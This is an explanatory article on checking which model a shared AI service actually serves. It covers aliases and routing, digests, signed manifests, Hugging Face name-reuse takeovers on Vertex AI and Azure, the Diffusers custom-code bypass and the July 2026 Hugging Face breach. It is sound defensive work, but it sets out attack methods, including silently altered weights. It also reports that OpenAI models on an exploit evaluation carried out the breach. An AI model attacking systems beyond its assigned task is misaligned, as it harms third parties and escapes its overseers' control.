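# Verifying the model that a shared AI service serves, and tracing which clients a substitution reached

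## What it means to serve the approved model

A shared model service is one deployed AI model, with the software and machines that run it, which many applications and organisations (its clients) call over a network. A bank's chat assistant, a translation tool and a hospital's letter-drafting program may all send requests to the same service, and none of them holds a copy of the model. Replacing the model therefore affects every client at once, and the clients don't need to change their own code.

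Before a shared AI service opens, somebody normally evaluates the model and approves it for use. The approved artifact is an exact set of files: the weights (the numbers that training produced), the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model processes) and the configuration. A substitution occurs when anything other than this artifact in its approved configuration answers a request. The term covers attacks, faults and deliberate decisions, because the client gets an answer from the wrong model in every case.

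A host may substitute another model for ordinary commercial reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host can cut its costs by running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 405-billion one, or a lower-precision copy of the larger model. A host under heavy load may also reroute requests to a variant with spare capacity. The client usually receives text and perhaps a few probabilities. It has no access to the weights or the machines, so it has to trust what the host says it is running.

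The developer trains the model, the host runs it, the client builds a product on it, and the client's customers act on the answers. The host depends on the developer's account of how the model was made. The client depends on the host to know which model it is using. The customers depend on the client, and often have no contract with the host or developer. An organisation can hold several of these roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot.

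### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer's claims application sends a letter to a hosted model for a summary, and names the model "production".

The application's settings hold an address and a model name. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the address setting changes where requests go but not which model answers them, according to the tool's documentation. The model setting takes either an alias or a full name, and the kind of full name depends on the host. Microsoft Foundry uses a deployment name, and Google Cloud uses a version name. To establish what a client asked for, an operator has to know what the model setting was on the day of the request.

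"Production" is an alias. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* defines an alias as a "mutable, named reference" to a model version and compares it to a tag in Docker, the container software. Whoever manages the model registry can move the alias to another version without changing the client's code. Google Cloud also requires one version of each model to carry the alias "default", which applies when a caller doesn't specify a version. If an administrator deletes that version, the alias automatically moves to the next most recent one, so a routine clean-up can change which version those callers get.

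A model's name is not a reliable guide to whether it refers to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new snapshots behind the name chat-latest on 7 October and 24 November 2026. The name gpt-5.6 looks like a particular model, but it is also an alias and routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies one fixed snapshot even though the name has no date, whereas the older claude-sonnet-4-5, also undated, points to the most recent dated version.

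A router sits behind the alias. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) identifies two places where configuration alone decides which model answers. Rules at the gateway determine which clients get which model version, and traffic-splitting rules behind the gateway can redirect requests to a different version. Neither set of rules changes the model's files. Two clients that send the same name in the same minute may get answers from different models. Operators use such splits to try out a new version on a small share of traffic. This is sensible practice, but it is also a substitution if nobody has approved the new version.

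The router then sends the request to a replica, one of several running copies of the model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied how replicas get their files in KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on clusters of machines. When the model is in ordinary object storage, each new replica downloads it through a reference that someone can change to point to other files, and KServe does not verify what was downloaded. If someone overwrites the stored files on Wednesday, replicas started on Tuesday keep serving the old model, while those started on Thursday serve the new one.

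Inside the replica, inference software such as vLLM translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that this software's implementation choices can alter numerical results even when the weights are unchanged. Anthropic fixes the weights for each model ID but reserves the right to change the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which selects each next token from the model's probabilities. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, but differences can be larger at other providers. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept both model names the same and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

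Last, a filter may block or rewrite the answer before the service returns it. The insurer's application can therefore receive something a good deal different from what the evaluators saw, even if the weights are exactly right.

### Digests, manifests and signatures

The files are the part of this path that an operator can check exactly. The instrument is the digest, a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's bytes. Under the OCI image specification, the Open Container Initiative's standard for packaging software, a digest consists of the algorithm's name and the result, for example "sha256:" and then 64 hexadecimal characters. If one byte of the file changes, the string changes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. *Caleta* (2026), a design for running language models locally with checks on what runs,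 gives the rule in one line. For file bytes *a*, declared length *b* and declared digest *h*, the software proceeds only if

|*a*| = *b* and SHA-256(*a*) = *h*.

The check is reliable only if *h* came from a trusted source. The OCI specification requires the digest to be communicated securely, because an attacker who can rewrite both the file and the digest stored beside it can make the altered file pass.

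A model is a folder of files, so in practice the operator works from a manifest, which lists each file with its digest. A single digest of the manifest can then identify the entire model. The tokenizer and configuration belong in the manifest as much as the weights do, because the wrong vocabulary file changes the input that correct weights receive from the same text.

A signature links the manifest to a signer, who applies a private key to it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the manifest and that nobody has altered it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers weights, configuration and tokenizer together. But a signature stays valid after a better version comes out. As Kliukovkin observes, any model that the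 accepted signer ever signed will pass, so an attacker who controls the storage can put back an older revision with known weaknesses. To confirm that the files are the version approved for this service, the operator needs a pinned digest, or a policy that specifies the expected model and version as well as the signer.

### What a matching digest leaves open

If the digest matches, the operator knows that the files are byte-for-byte identical to the ones the evaluators tested. The evaluation's results therefore apply to these files, with the same gaps. If an intruder planted a backdoor during training and the evaluators missed it, the backdoored model is the approved model, and its digest will match on every machine that serves it.

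A partial remedy for conventional software is to have an independent party rebuild the program from its source code and compare digests, since a mismatch exposes tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because GPU scheduling and floating-point rounding vary between runs. The variation compounds over millions of training steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights. A different digest after retraining therefore doesn't show whether the original model was tampered with. Google (2025) argues that developers should sign models during training and that users should verify them before every use, and it accordingly states its assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

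*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim reports something like a benchmark score. A signer may attach all three to one model, but recomputing the digest tests only the integrity claim, so the user has to trust the signer for the other two. The paper states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

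A matching digest doesn't make a file safe to open either, a limit that *Caleta* also acknowledges. Roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public model hub, had valid digests but ran arbitrary code on any machine that loaded them. Researchers disclosed these models in February 2024, as Cesarano and Monperrus recall.

### Derived artifacts

A digest can also change when nothing is wrong. Hosts often convert the approved files before serving them. They may quantize the weights, storing each number at lower precision to save memory and time, or compile the model for a particular chip. The converted model has different bytes and therefore a different digest, though people commonly still call it by the original's name. But quantization can measurably reduce accuracy, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning or that sit close to a decision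 boundary.

If an operator's list contains only the original's digest, the check then rejects the files that the service is supposed to run, and eventually someone switches the check off. It is better to treat the conversion as a separate release, which means evaluating the derived artifact, approving its digest, and recording with it the original's digest, the conversion software and the settings. CoSAI asks for a new signature on every altered model, including quantized ones, and treats a consumer who makes a derived model as a producer, with the same duties.

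If a researcher finds a backdoor in the original weights, the link back to the original lets the operator look up every derived version. A second party can sometimes verify this link. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantization among the deterministic steps, so that party could repeat the conversion and compare digests, which nobody can do for training. The approval record distinguishes a legitimate product from a substitution. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed swap to an 8-bit copy as a substitution, but the same file is a legitimate product if the operator has evaluated, approved and disclosed it.

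### Activation, serving time and tracing

Three questions about a service are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

Activation is when a replica loads a model and begins to receive requests. A digest check can show whether the replica loaded the right files if the check happens close enough to loading. CoSAI recommends checking just before the model goes from disk into memory. An earlier check can miss later changes. For example, a cluster may look up a movable reference when it schedules a replica but download the files some time later, after the reference has moved. Even after a check at start-up, Kliukovkin notes, another program with access to the same disk volume could alter the files, and in KServe a model server that restarts on its own rereads its local copy without a new check.

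Serving time is the period after activation, while the model answers requests. Verification during this period has to check that the service is still using the approved files in the approved configuration. A digest check that passed in the morning is weak evidence about the afternoon, because an administrator can move an alias, change a traffic split or update a classifier while the loaded weights remain correct. The evidence has to come from the running service, through its logs, tests of its outputs, or attestation, which is a signed statement from a machine's hardware about the software the machine started with.

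Tracing means finding out which clients got answers from the wrong model. Cesarano and Monperrus propose that the service tag every response with identifiers for the weights, prompt template, retrieval index (the searchable document store that some systems use), filter configuration and sampling parameters that produced it. They report that mainstream serving software does not do this. OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many models, provides a weaker record. It returns the specific model name to which an alias resolved and keeps that name in an activity log. This helps a client notice when an alias such as "latest" starts pointing to a different model. However, the intermediary supplies the name, and the name does not identify the files behind it.

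Good evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others. A service can load the right files but send a tenth of its traffic to a different model. Its operator can find and fix the fault within an hour and still not know which clients were affected.

### Assumed and traced impact

To find those clients, an operator needs a dependency inventory, a record of which clients depend on which service, alias and artifact, and during which period. It is easiest to picture as a graph, with the service as a single node and an arrow to each of its clients. Any client that passes the answers on has further arrows to its own customers. Cen and colleagues, who map relations between whole organisations, call everything reachable along such arrows a node's descendants, down to the end users. Their dataset covers about 9,700 organisations and draws on more than 13,000 public documents. It omits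 private deals, as they acknowledge, so an outsider's map of this kind cannot replace the host's own records of who called what.

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) draws its graphs in the other direction, from a model back to the data and models that went into it, but its way of labelling arrows suits an inventory well. Each arrow can carry a type, a date and the evidence for it. The paper also distinguishes static dependencies, where one thing uses another once, from dynamic ones, where it relies on the other in real time. The insurer's application has a dynamic dependency because it calls the service for every letter, and it stops receiving wrong answers when the operator restores the right model. A client that used the service for one afternoon to label a training set has a static dependency, and it keeps the wrong model's labels until somebody finds and removes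 them.

With an inventory, the operator can state the assumed impact of a substitution, which is every client listed under the affected service and alias during the affected period. The traced impact is the set of clients with a record of receiving an affected answer. The difference between the two depends on how requests are routed. If one of a service's four replicas loaded the wrong files and the router distributes requests evenly at random, a client that sent *n* requests received no affected answers with probability (3/4)ⁿ. That probability is 75% for one request, about 6% for ten, and practically zero for a hundred, so the assumption is nearly always right for heavy users but mostly wrong for occasional ones. If the router instead keeps each client on one replica, about three quarters of the clients are unaffected, and the rest received only affected answers.

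Tracing can also find people the inventory didn't list, such as a reseller's customers. A missing log is not evidence that an answer came from the approved model. An operator who has to warn clients quickly would therefore start with the assumed group and remove a client only when the records show that all of its answers came from the approved model.

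## Reused model names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues

Hosts often get the open models they offer from Hugging Face, where each model is identified by the name of the account that published it followed by the model's own name, as in distilbert/distilgpt2. Software that requests a model by this identifier receives whatever files the account holds under it at the time.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a stranger can take over such an address. They work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They took over the names of models that Google and Microsoft were offering to cloud customers, and both platforms then ran the files the researchers had uploaded. The researchers did not need to break into an account or move an alias.

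### How a name changes hands

Hugging Face account names are unique, but when an owner deletes or renames an account, anyone can register the old name and create models with the same names as the old ones. According to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their usernames. In October 2023, Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* described how renaming frees a name, after the company's researchers renamed a test account and found that anyone could register the old name.

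After a plain deletion, requests for the model fail with a "not found" error until somebody registers the name again, which gives engineers a chance to notice the deletion.

Users get no such warning when a model is transferred to another account. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired models to its own Hugging Face account and deletes the acquired company's empty account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new location, so programs that use the old names keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a model under the old model name, the new model takes precedence over the redirect, and programs that still use the old name can receive the stranger's files without any error.

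### The demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green tick marks those that Google has verified as deployable. Saraf and Balassiano checked the listed models' authors against Hugging Face and found several models that still had the tick after their authors had deleted their accounts. The tick stayed with the model's name although the files Google had tested were gone.

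The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model under the old model name. The model contained code that connected back to their servers once Vertex AI deployed it. Through that connection they could run commands inside the endpoint, the environment that runs the model and answers requests. They describe the endpoint as a dedicated container with limited scope within Google's cloud, so the test does not show that an attacker could have reached other customers' machines.

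They repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, whose catalogue also listed models from deleted accounts. They obtained the Azure endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do.

Saraf and Balassiano removed the malicious code after each test, and they report no case of a real attacker using the method. An attacker could make an upload harder to notice than theirs by leaving out the malicious code and altering the weights of a working model, which would then give some wrong answers but open no suspicious connections.

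The same weakness existed outside the two catalogues. Researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to Hugging Face names anyone could register. In some projects the name was a default setting, so a user who left the option blank would get the abandoned model. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, offered thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and several of them had reusable names. The researchers give no exact counts and do not establish what share of models or projects was affected.

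### Why one entry exposes every customer

A catalogue entry refers to a model by name, and all customers use the same entry. When a customer deploys from it, the platform looks up the name, fetches the files and starts the model. If someone else has taken over the name, every customer who deploys from the entry afterwards gets the new owner's files. Each of those customers may run its own shared model service, used by many applications.

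The customer's configuration stays the same. It holds the catalogue's name for the model, the machine type and the endpoint address, all of which are still correct. The change happened in a Hugging Face account that the customer may never have looked at. Many engineers would start by reviewing recent configuration changes, but that review would not reveal it.

An endpoint that was running before the takeover still has the original files, at least until it fetches the model again. The affected customers are therefore those whose deployments fetched files between the takeover and the removal of the stranger's model. To trace them, the platform needs a record of each deployment with the customer, the time and the digest of the files received.

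### Pinning to a commit

Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, in which every saved version, called a commit, has an identifier computed from its files and the history before it. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers request a specific commit as well as the model's name. A stranger who takes over the name can't put different files behind the old identifier, so the request fails. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face officially gives the same advice.

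Pinning therefore causes an outage where the service would otherwise have loaded a substituted model. An outage is better, but the operator has to plan for it. If the model's author deletes their account, the pinned commit disappears too, and a service that downloads the model for each new replica can't add capacity until somebody finds the files elsewhere.

A pin also protects only the requests that include it. Programs commonly load the tokenizer and the weights with separate commands, and a developer who pins one can forget to pin the other. Customers of a catalogue may have no way to set a pin, because the platform makes the request to Hugging Face. And a developer who chooses the commit after the takeover will pin the stranger's files.

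A client that stays pinned to one version of a model misses later updates. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) covered 52,227 models and found that about a third had changes to the model files, and about a third had changes to data or configuration files. A pinned client receives none of these changes, including corrections to a faulty tokenizer or a bad setting. Pinning matters slightly less than this suggests, because many developers publish a new version as a separate repository, which an unpinned client following the old name would also miss.

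An automatic update is also a substitution, and it arrives by the same route as the attack, so a program that accepts the newest model under a name can't distinguish the two. The operator therefore needs someone to watch the original repository, evaluate changes and update the pinned version. Otherwise, the service can run for years with a fault that the author has already fixed.

### Keeping a private copy

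For sensitive or production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the model, then copying it to storage that the operator controls. Replicas then load from the copy, so whatever happens to the original account no longer affects them. The copy also stays available during trouble at Hugging Face, such as the cyberattack that Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (July 2026).

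One cost of keeping older versions of a model is storage. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each older version the operator keeps in case it has to revert takes up as much again. A large cloud platform can afford this more easily for the popular models in its catalogue than for thousands of rarely used ones.

A private copy also moves the risk to the operator's own storage, where anyone with write access can replace the files. The operator still has to check the files' digests when loading them, preferably against a signed manifest.

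The private copy has the same problem with updates as the pin. If the author withdraws a model because of a serious flaw, a pinned download will fail the next time a replica starts, but a private copy will keep working, so the operator may not notice the withdrawal. An operator can reduce this risk by storing the original account, commit and date with the copy, and regularly checking whether the original still exists. The commit also helps to establish that the copy came from the right author, if the operator can match it to a record from before the account changed hands.

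### Scanning for deleted authors

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have gone, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment to Vertex AI. This protects every customer, including those unaware of the problem. The other two remedies can do the same only if the platform applies them.

With a daily scan, a model can still be deployed for up to a day after its author's account is deleted. A scan that checks only whether the account exists leaves a worse gap, because if a stranger registers the name between two scans, the entry will look valid. The platform could close this gap by recording the commit it verified and checking each deployment against it, which amounts to pinning. Saraf and Balassiano do not describe how Google's scan handles this case. Blocking new deployments also does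 not protect a customer who has already deployed the wrong files.

Operators can also scan their own code for risky names, but they first have to find where the names appear. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 401 open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models and found references to these models scattered over code, configuration files and documentation. Only 21.2% of the projects documented them outside the code. Saraf and Balassiano therefore advise searching default settings and even comments. Such a scan will still miss names that a program assembles while it runs or receives from a user.

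Model names that redirect need particular attention because they keep working until someone else claims the old account name. Legit Security advises replacing each one with the address it currently leads to, a small edit that removes the dependence on the old account.

### The rules on name reuse in late 2026

All three remedies would matter less if Hugging Face never made a used name available again. It has had a partial rule of this kind since at least 2023, when it told Legit Security about an internal mechanism for popular names. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* explained that the mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models, while the rest had to be handled by hand. Liav Caspi, Legit Security's co-founder, doubted that this could scale.

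The mechanism had already failed to stop Legit Security from taking over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face blocked the name by hand after Legit Security reported it. Two years later, Unit 42 could still register names that appeared in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, so the mechanism did not cover those names either.

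GitHub's *Renaming an organization* gives a more definite rule for container images, which are packaged programs. When an organisation changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old name of any public image with more than 5,000 downloads. Hugging Face could publish a similar threshold, but download counts are a poor measure of exposure for models. A shared service can download a model once and then answer requests from thousands of clients, so a model with few downloads may still have many users. Retiring every name that has ever held a public model would avoid the problem, but nobody could use those names again.

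By October 2026 there was no public sign that Hugging Face had made such a change, though the evidence is thin. A March 2025 version of its *Repository Settings* lists who may rename or transfer a repository but contains no rule about reserving the old name. Its changelog for 28 May to 30 June 2026 doesn't mention the subject. In the July 2026 forum thread *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model*, a user who doesn't work for the company had looked for its policy on renamed organisations and found clear documentation of redirects for single repositories, but nothing equally clear for whole organisations.

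Google's daily scan is the only platform change that Unit 42 reported. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* notes that the researchers notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describes a response only from Google. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that they had discussed the issue with the companies and that the risk still existed. Until Hugging Face or Microsoft announces a change, an operator should assume that a deleted author's name can be registered again and that a catalogue may still fetch models by that name.

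## Signature checks before a model starts

Pinning a commit or keeping a private copy limits which files a replica can fetch, but the replica can still get the wrong ones if, for example, someone overwrites the private copy. An operator can guard against this by running software that checks the files against a signed manifest whenever a model starts, and blocks the start if they don't match. This works between companies only if developers sign their models in a format that other companies' tools can read.

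### The OpenSSF format

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing models that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released in June 2025. Maruseac and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer wrote the accompanying introduction.

Suppose a developer signs a model with a dozen weight files, a tokenizer and a configuration file. The signing tool first computes a digest of each file. A single digest over the whole folder would also work, but CoSAI recommends it only for small models, because with separate digests the tool can hash several files at once. Separate digests also let a user download and check only part of a repository, such as one file format when the repository holds the same weights in several.

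The tool then lists the file names and digests in a manifest, puts the list into a standard form and signs it. It packs the manifest, the signature and the material for verifying it into one small file, which the developer publishes beside the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls this a detached signature. Because the signature is in a separate file, the developer doesn't have to alter the weights, and the same method works for every model format.

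The user's tool checks the signature on the manifest first, and then recomputes the digests from the files on disk. For a manifest *M* that lists files *fᵢ* with digests *hᵢ*, a signature *s* and the signer's public key *K*, the model passes if

Verify(*K*, *M*, *s*) = true, and SHA-256(*fᵢ*) = *hᵢ* for every file *i* in *M*.

These conditions cover only the files listed in the manifest, so if an attacker adds a file to the folder, every listed digest is still correct. CoSAI suggests that model hubs reject uploads containing unlisted files. An operator should do the same, because some libraries will run code in a model's folder.

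The user also needs to know whose key *K* is. OMS accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, and it also works with Sigstore, an open-source project that lets developers sign without having to protect a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. The developer, or the automated workflow that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that names this identity. The tool signs the model and records the signature and certificate in an append-only log. With proof of the log entry, users can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

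The person who verifies the model has to tell the tool which identity and identity provider to expect. Otherwise, a pass shows only that somebody signed the files, and an attacker can log in and sign files too. Sigstore overstates the log's protection when it claims that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The log only makes such a signature visible, so the company has to watch for signatures it didn't authorise, and a user may load the model before anyone notices.

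### NVIDIA's signed catalogue

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and claims that this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. HiddenLayer names Kaggle as another hub that is adopting the format. Signed models in NGC carry a "Signed" badge, but a customer still has to check the signature to find out whether the downloaded files match it.

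NVIDIA signs all the models in its catalogue, including those that other companies developed, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. A successful check therefore shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that they are the ones Meta released. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature also can't reveal a change that an insider made before then. For this reason, CoSAI recommends signing models at the end of training as well as at publication.

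Many customers run these models with NIM, NVIDIA's packaged serving software. NIM automatically compares the files it downloads with a list of checksums, which are digests used to confirm that a file arrived intact. This catches damaged or incomplete downloads, and also deliberate replacements if the attacker couldn't change the list.

The customer has to carry out the signature check as a separate procedure, which NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes. The customer finds out which version of the model the NIM container uses, downloads that version and its signature from the catalogue, downloads NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs the OpenSSF tool on the files.

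As written, these steps check a second copy of the model, which the customer downloads into a new folder. The container loads the copy that it downloaded for itself. A pass is therefore good evidence of what the catalogue holds under that version, but only indirect evidence of what the service is running. For the signature to protect the service, the operator should run the tool on the folder from which the service loads its model.

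The customer downloads the certificate from the same NVIDIA service as the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could supply altered files with a matching certificate. The operator can prevent this by keeping an earlier certificate and using it for every later check.

The operator also has to check the version, because an older signed version would also pass the signature check. NVIDIA's example uses a version of Llama 3.1 tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that NVIDIA published an earlier version without the fix.

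### Blocking the start in Kubernetes

A service that starts new replicas automatically, at any hour, needs a signature check that also runs automatically. Many such services run on Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers and starts each replica as a pod, a set of one or more containers that run together. On 23 June 2025, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced the Model Validation Operator, a program that adds a signature check to this process. Kubernetes users call this kind of add-on an operator, but "validator" is less confusing where human operators are also involved.

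An administrator configures the validator with the locations of the model and its signature, and the identity that should have signed the model. The administrator then adds a specific label to every pod that needs the check. When Kubernetes is about to create a pod with this label, the validator intercepts the request and adds an extra container that verifies the model's signature before the main container can start. The model server starts only if verification succeeds; otherwise, the extra container exits with an error and the pod does not start.

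The label is a weak point because the validator ignores any pod without it. If someone forgets the label in a new deployment, the model server starts unchecked, with no sign that the label is missing. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes next creates the pod. An administrator can reduce the risk with a separate cluster rule that rejects unlabeled pods that use the model storage.

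The first version also could check only models on storage that the cluster mounts as a folder. It supported only one set of verification settings per namespace, a subdivision of a Kubernetes cluster, so a team with models from two signers had to put them in separate namespaces. Sigstore called it an early proof of concept and alpha software.

Reading every file before each start also takes time. A machine that can read and hash two gigabytes a second needs almost seven minutes for the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-parameter model. That is a serious delay for a service that adds replicas when traffic rises. The Sigstore project hopes to shorten the delay by packaging models like container images and verifying only the signed manifest before admission. This would be just as safe if the software that later fetches the files compared each one with the manifest.

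A check can fail because of a mistake as well as an attack. If somebody forgets to copy the signature file or enters the wrong identity, no new replica will start. Running replicas continue to answer requests, so the operator usually has some time to investigate. The danger is that an engineer under pressure removes the label so that new replicas can start. Alerting a second person whenever someone removes the label would make this harder to do without being noticed.

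The software has progressed slowly since 2025. Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes to companies, included the validator in its Trusted Artifact Signer product as a "Technology Preview". Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 advise against using such features in production. Red Hat's signing tool still had the same label on PyPI, the public index of Python software, on 27 April 2026. The validator's instructions, *model validation operator*, now also describe an option to recheck the model at intervals while the pod runs. These checks can detect files changed after the start, but the model server may already have the original weights in memory, so a changed file on disk doesn't prove that any client received a wrong answer.

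### A proposed promotion gate

An operator may know very little about a model file even when it has a valid signature from the right developer. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an "attestation-aware" gate that models must pass before an organisation trains with, fine-tunes or deploys them. The paper uses "attestation" for any signed claim about an artifact, which is broader than the hardware statement the word often denotes.

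The gate takes two bundles of claims. The training claims cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of chip, and a record of the run with the digests of its outputs. The release claims cover the artifact's name, digest and file format, whether it includes code of its own, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. The signer ties the training claims to the digest of the exact files, so nobody can reuse them for a different model.

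The gate checks the file format and signatures, scans the files for dangerous code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It can also use findings from any tools the organisation already has for monitoring running software. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a format that allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the model to a safer format. If a trial run in an isolated environment then shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

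Quarantine is a sensible way to handle models that lack a full set of signed claims. Most models on public hubs fall into this group, and teams would soon switch off a gate that blocked them all. But someone must then decide whether to approve each quarantined model, and a team in a hurry may approve most of them.

Tan and colleagues have not tested the gate, and their position paper reports no results. They plan to test it on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the fraction of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that quarantined every model would get a perfect coverage score, so the result will mean little without their other planned measurements, which include the time per model and the number of harmless models the gate stops.

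Regardless of the test, the operator still has to trust the signer's claims about training, and Tan and colleagues accept that scanning can't reliably find a subtle backdoor. The gate's most dependable benefit to a shared service may be its record of each decision. If that record includes the digest and the time, an operator who later learns that a model is bad can look up when it was admitted and into which environment.

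### Between the check and the load

Every check so far happens before the software uses the files, and the files can change in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and sound, had several such flaws. Developers install it about 200,000 times a day.

Some models come with their own code, which could do anything on the machine that loads it. Diffusers is therefore supposed to refuse this code unless the user has explicitly allowed it. Zaban and Shani of Zafran Labs, a security company's research group, showed in *FaceHugger* (27 July 2026) that a malicious repository could get its code past this safeguard.

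Diffusers performed the safety check while downloading the model, but a later step chose which code to load. In one flaw, the two steps used different rules to recognise a repository's own code, so the later step could run a file that the check had missed. In another, the library downloaded the configuration file first and everything else in a second request. Each request fetched the newest version of the repository by default, but the check covered only the configuration file from the first request. If the repository changed in the fraction of a second between the requests, the library could run unchecked code.

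Another user reported three more variants. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes them to the check being in the download function instead of where the library loads code. This matters to operators who keep private copies, because Diffusers skipped the download function, and therefore the check, when it loaded a model from a local folder.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code, so every route has to pass it. Zaban and Shani date this release to 30 April 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. Operators had almost three months to upgrade before the detailed account appeared, but many may not have known they needed to, since a library like this is often deep inside an old container image.

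A similar flaw affects Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. When a user has approved a repository's code, Transformers records the commit at the start, but some of its functions don't pass the commit on, so it can fetch newer code than the user approved. It prints a warning but still runs the code. Zaban and Shani report that Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but they mention no fix.

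The general remedy is to choose the version once, use it for every later request, and check the same copy that the software will load. Pinning a commit keeps the version the same across requests, and Zaban and Shani recommend it alongside the upgrade. Pinning would have closed the gap between the two download requests by making both fetch the same files. It would not have helped with a repository that was malicious from the start, where the check and the loader handled the same unchanged file differently.

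A signature has the same limitation, because a malicious developer can sign malicious files. Operators therefore need the code safeguard to protect them from a developer they shouldn't have trusted. They also need the signature check to catch alterations by others. If an outsider alters a repository during a download, the files won't match the developer's signed manifest, and a tool that verifies the complete set before running anything will reject them.

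The Kubernetes validator leaves a gap too, because the model server reads the files again from the same storage after the extra container has approved them. Sigstore's example doesn't mount the storage as read-only. A read-only mount would stop the model server's own pod from altering the files, though another pod with write access still could. A safer arrangement gives write access only to the process that installs approved models, which puts each new version in a new folder and never overwrites an old one. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models, goes further and checks the data on every read from disk.

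### What Hugging Face's users could confirm in July 2026

The cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the possibility that someone had altered models at their source. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The attackers then obtained cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI's own models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they had been working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks a model to write attacks on known software flaws.

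Thousands of services download their models from Hugging Face, so their operators needed to know whether those models had changed. In its first statement, the company said it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages, but for public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". The second claim is weaker because it means that investigators looked for signs of a change and saw none, so its value depends on where they looked.

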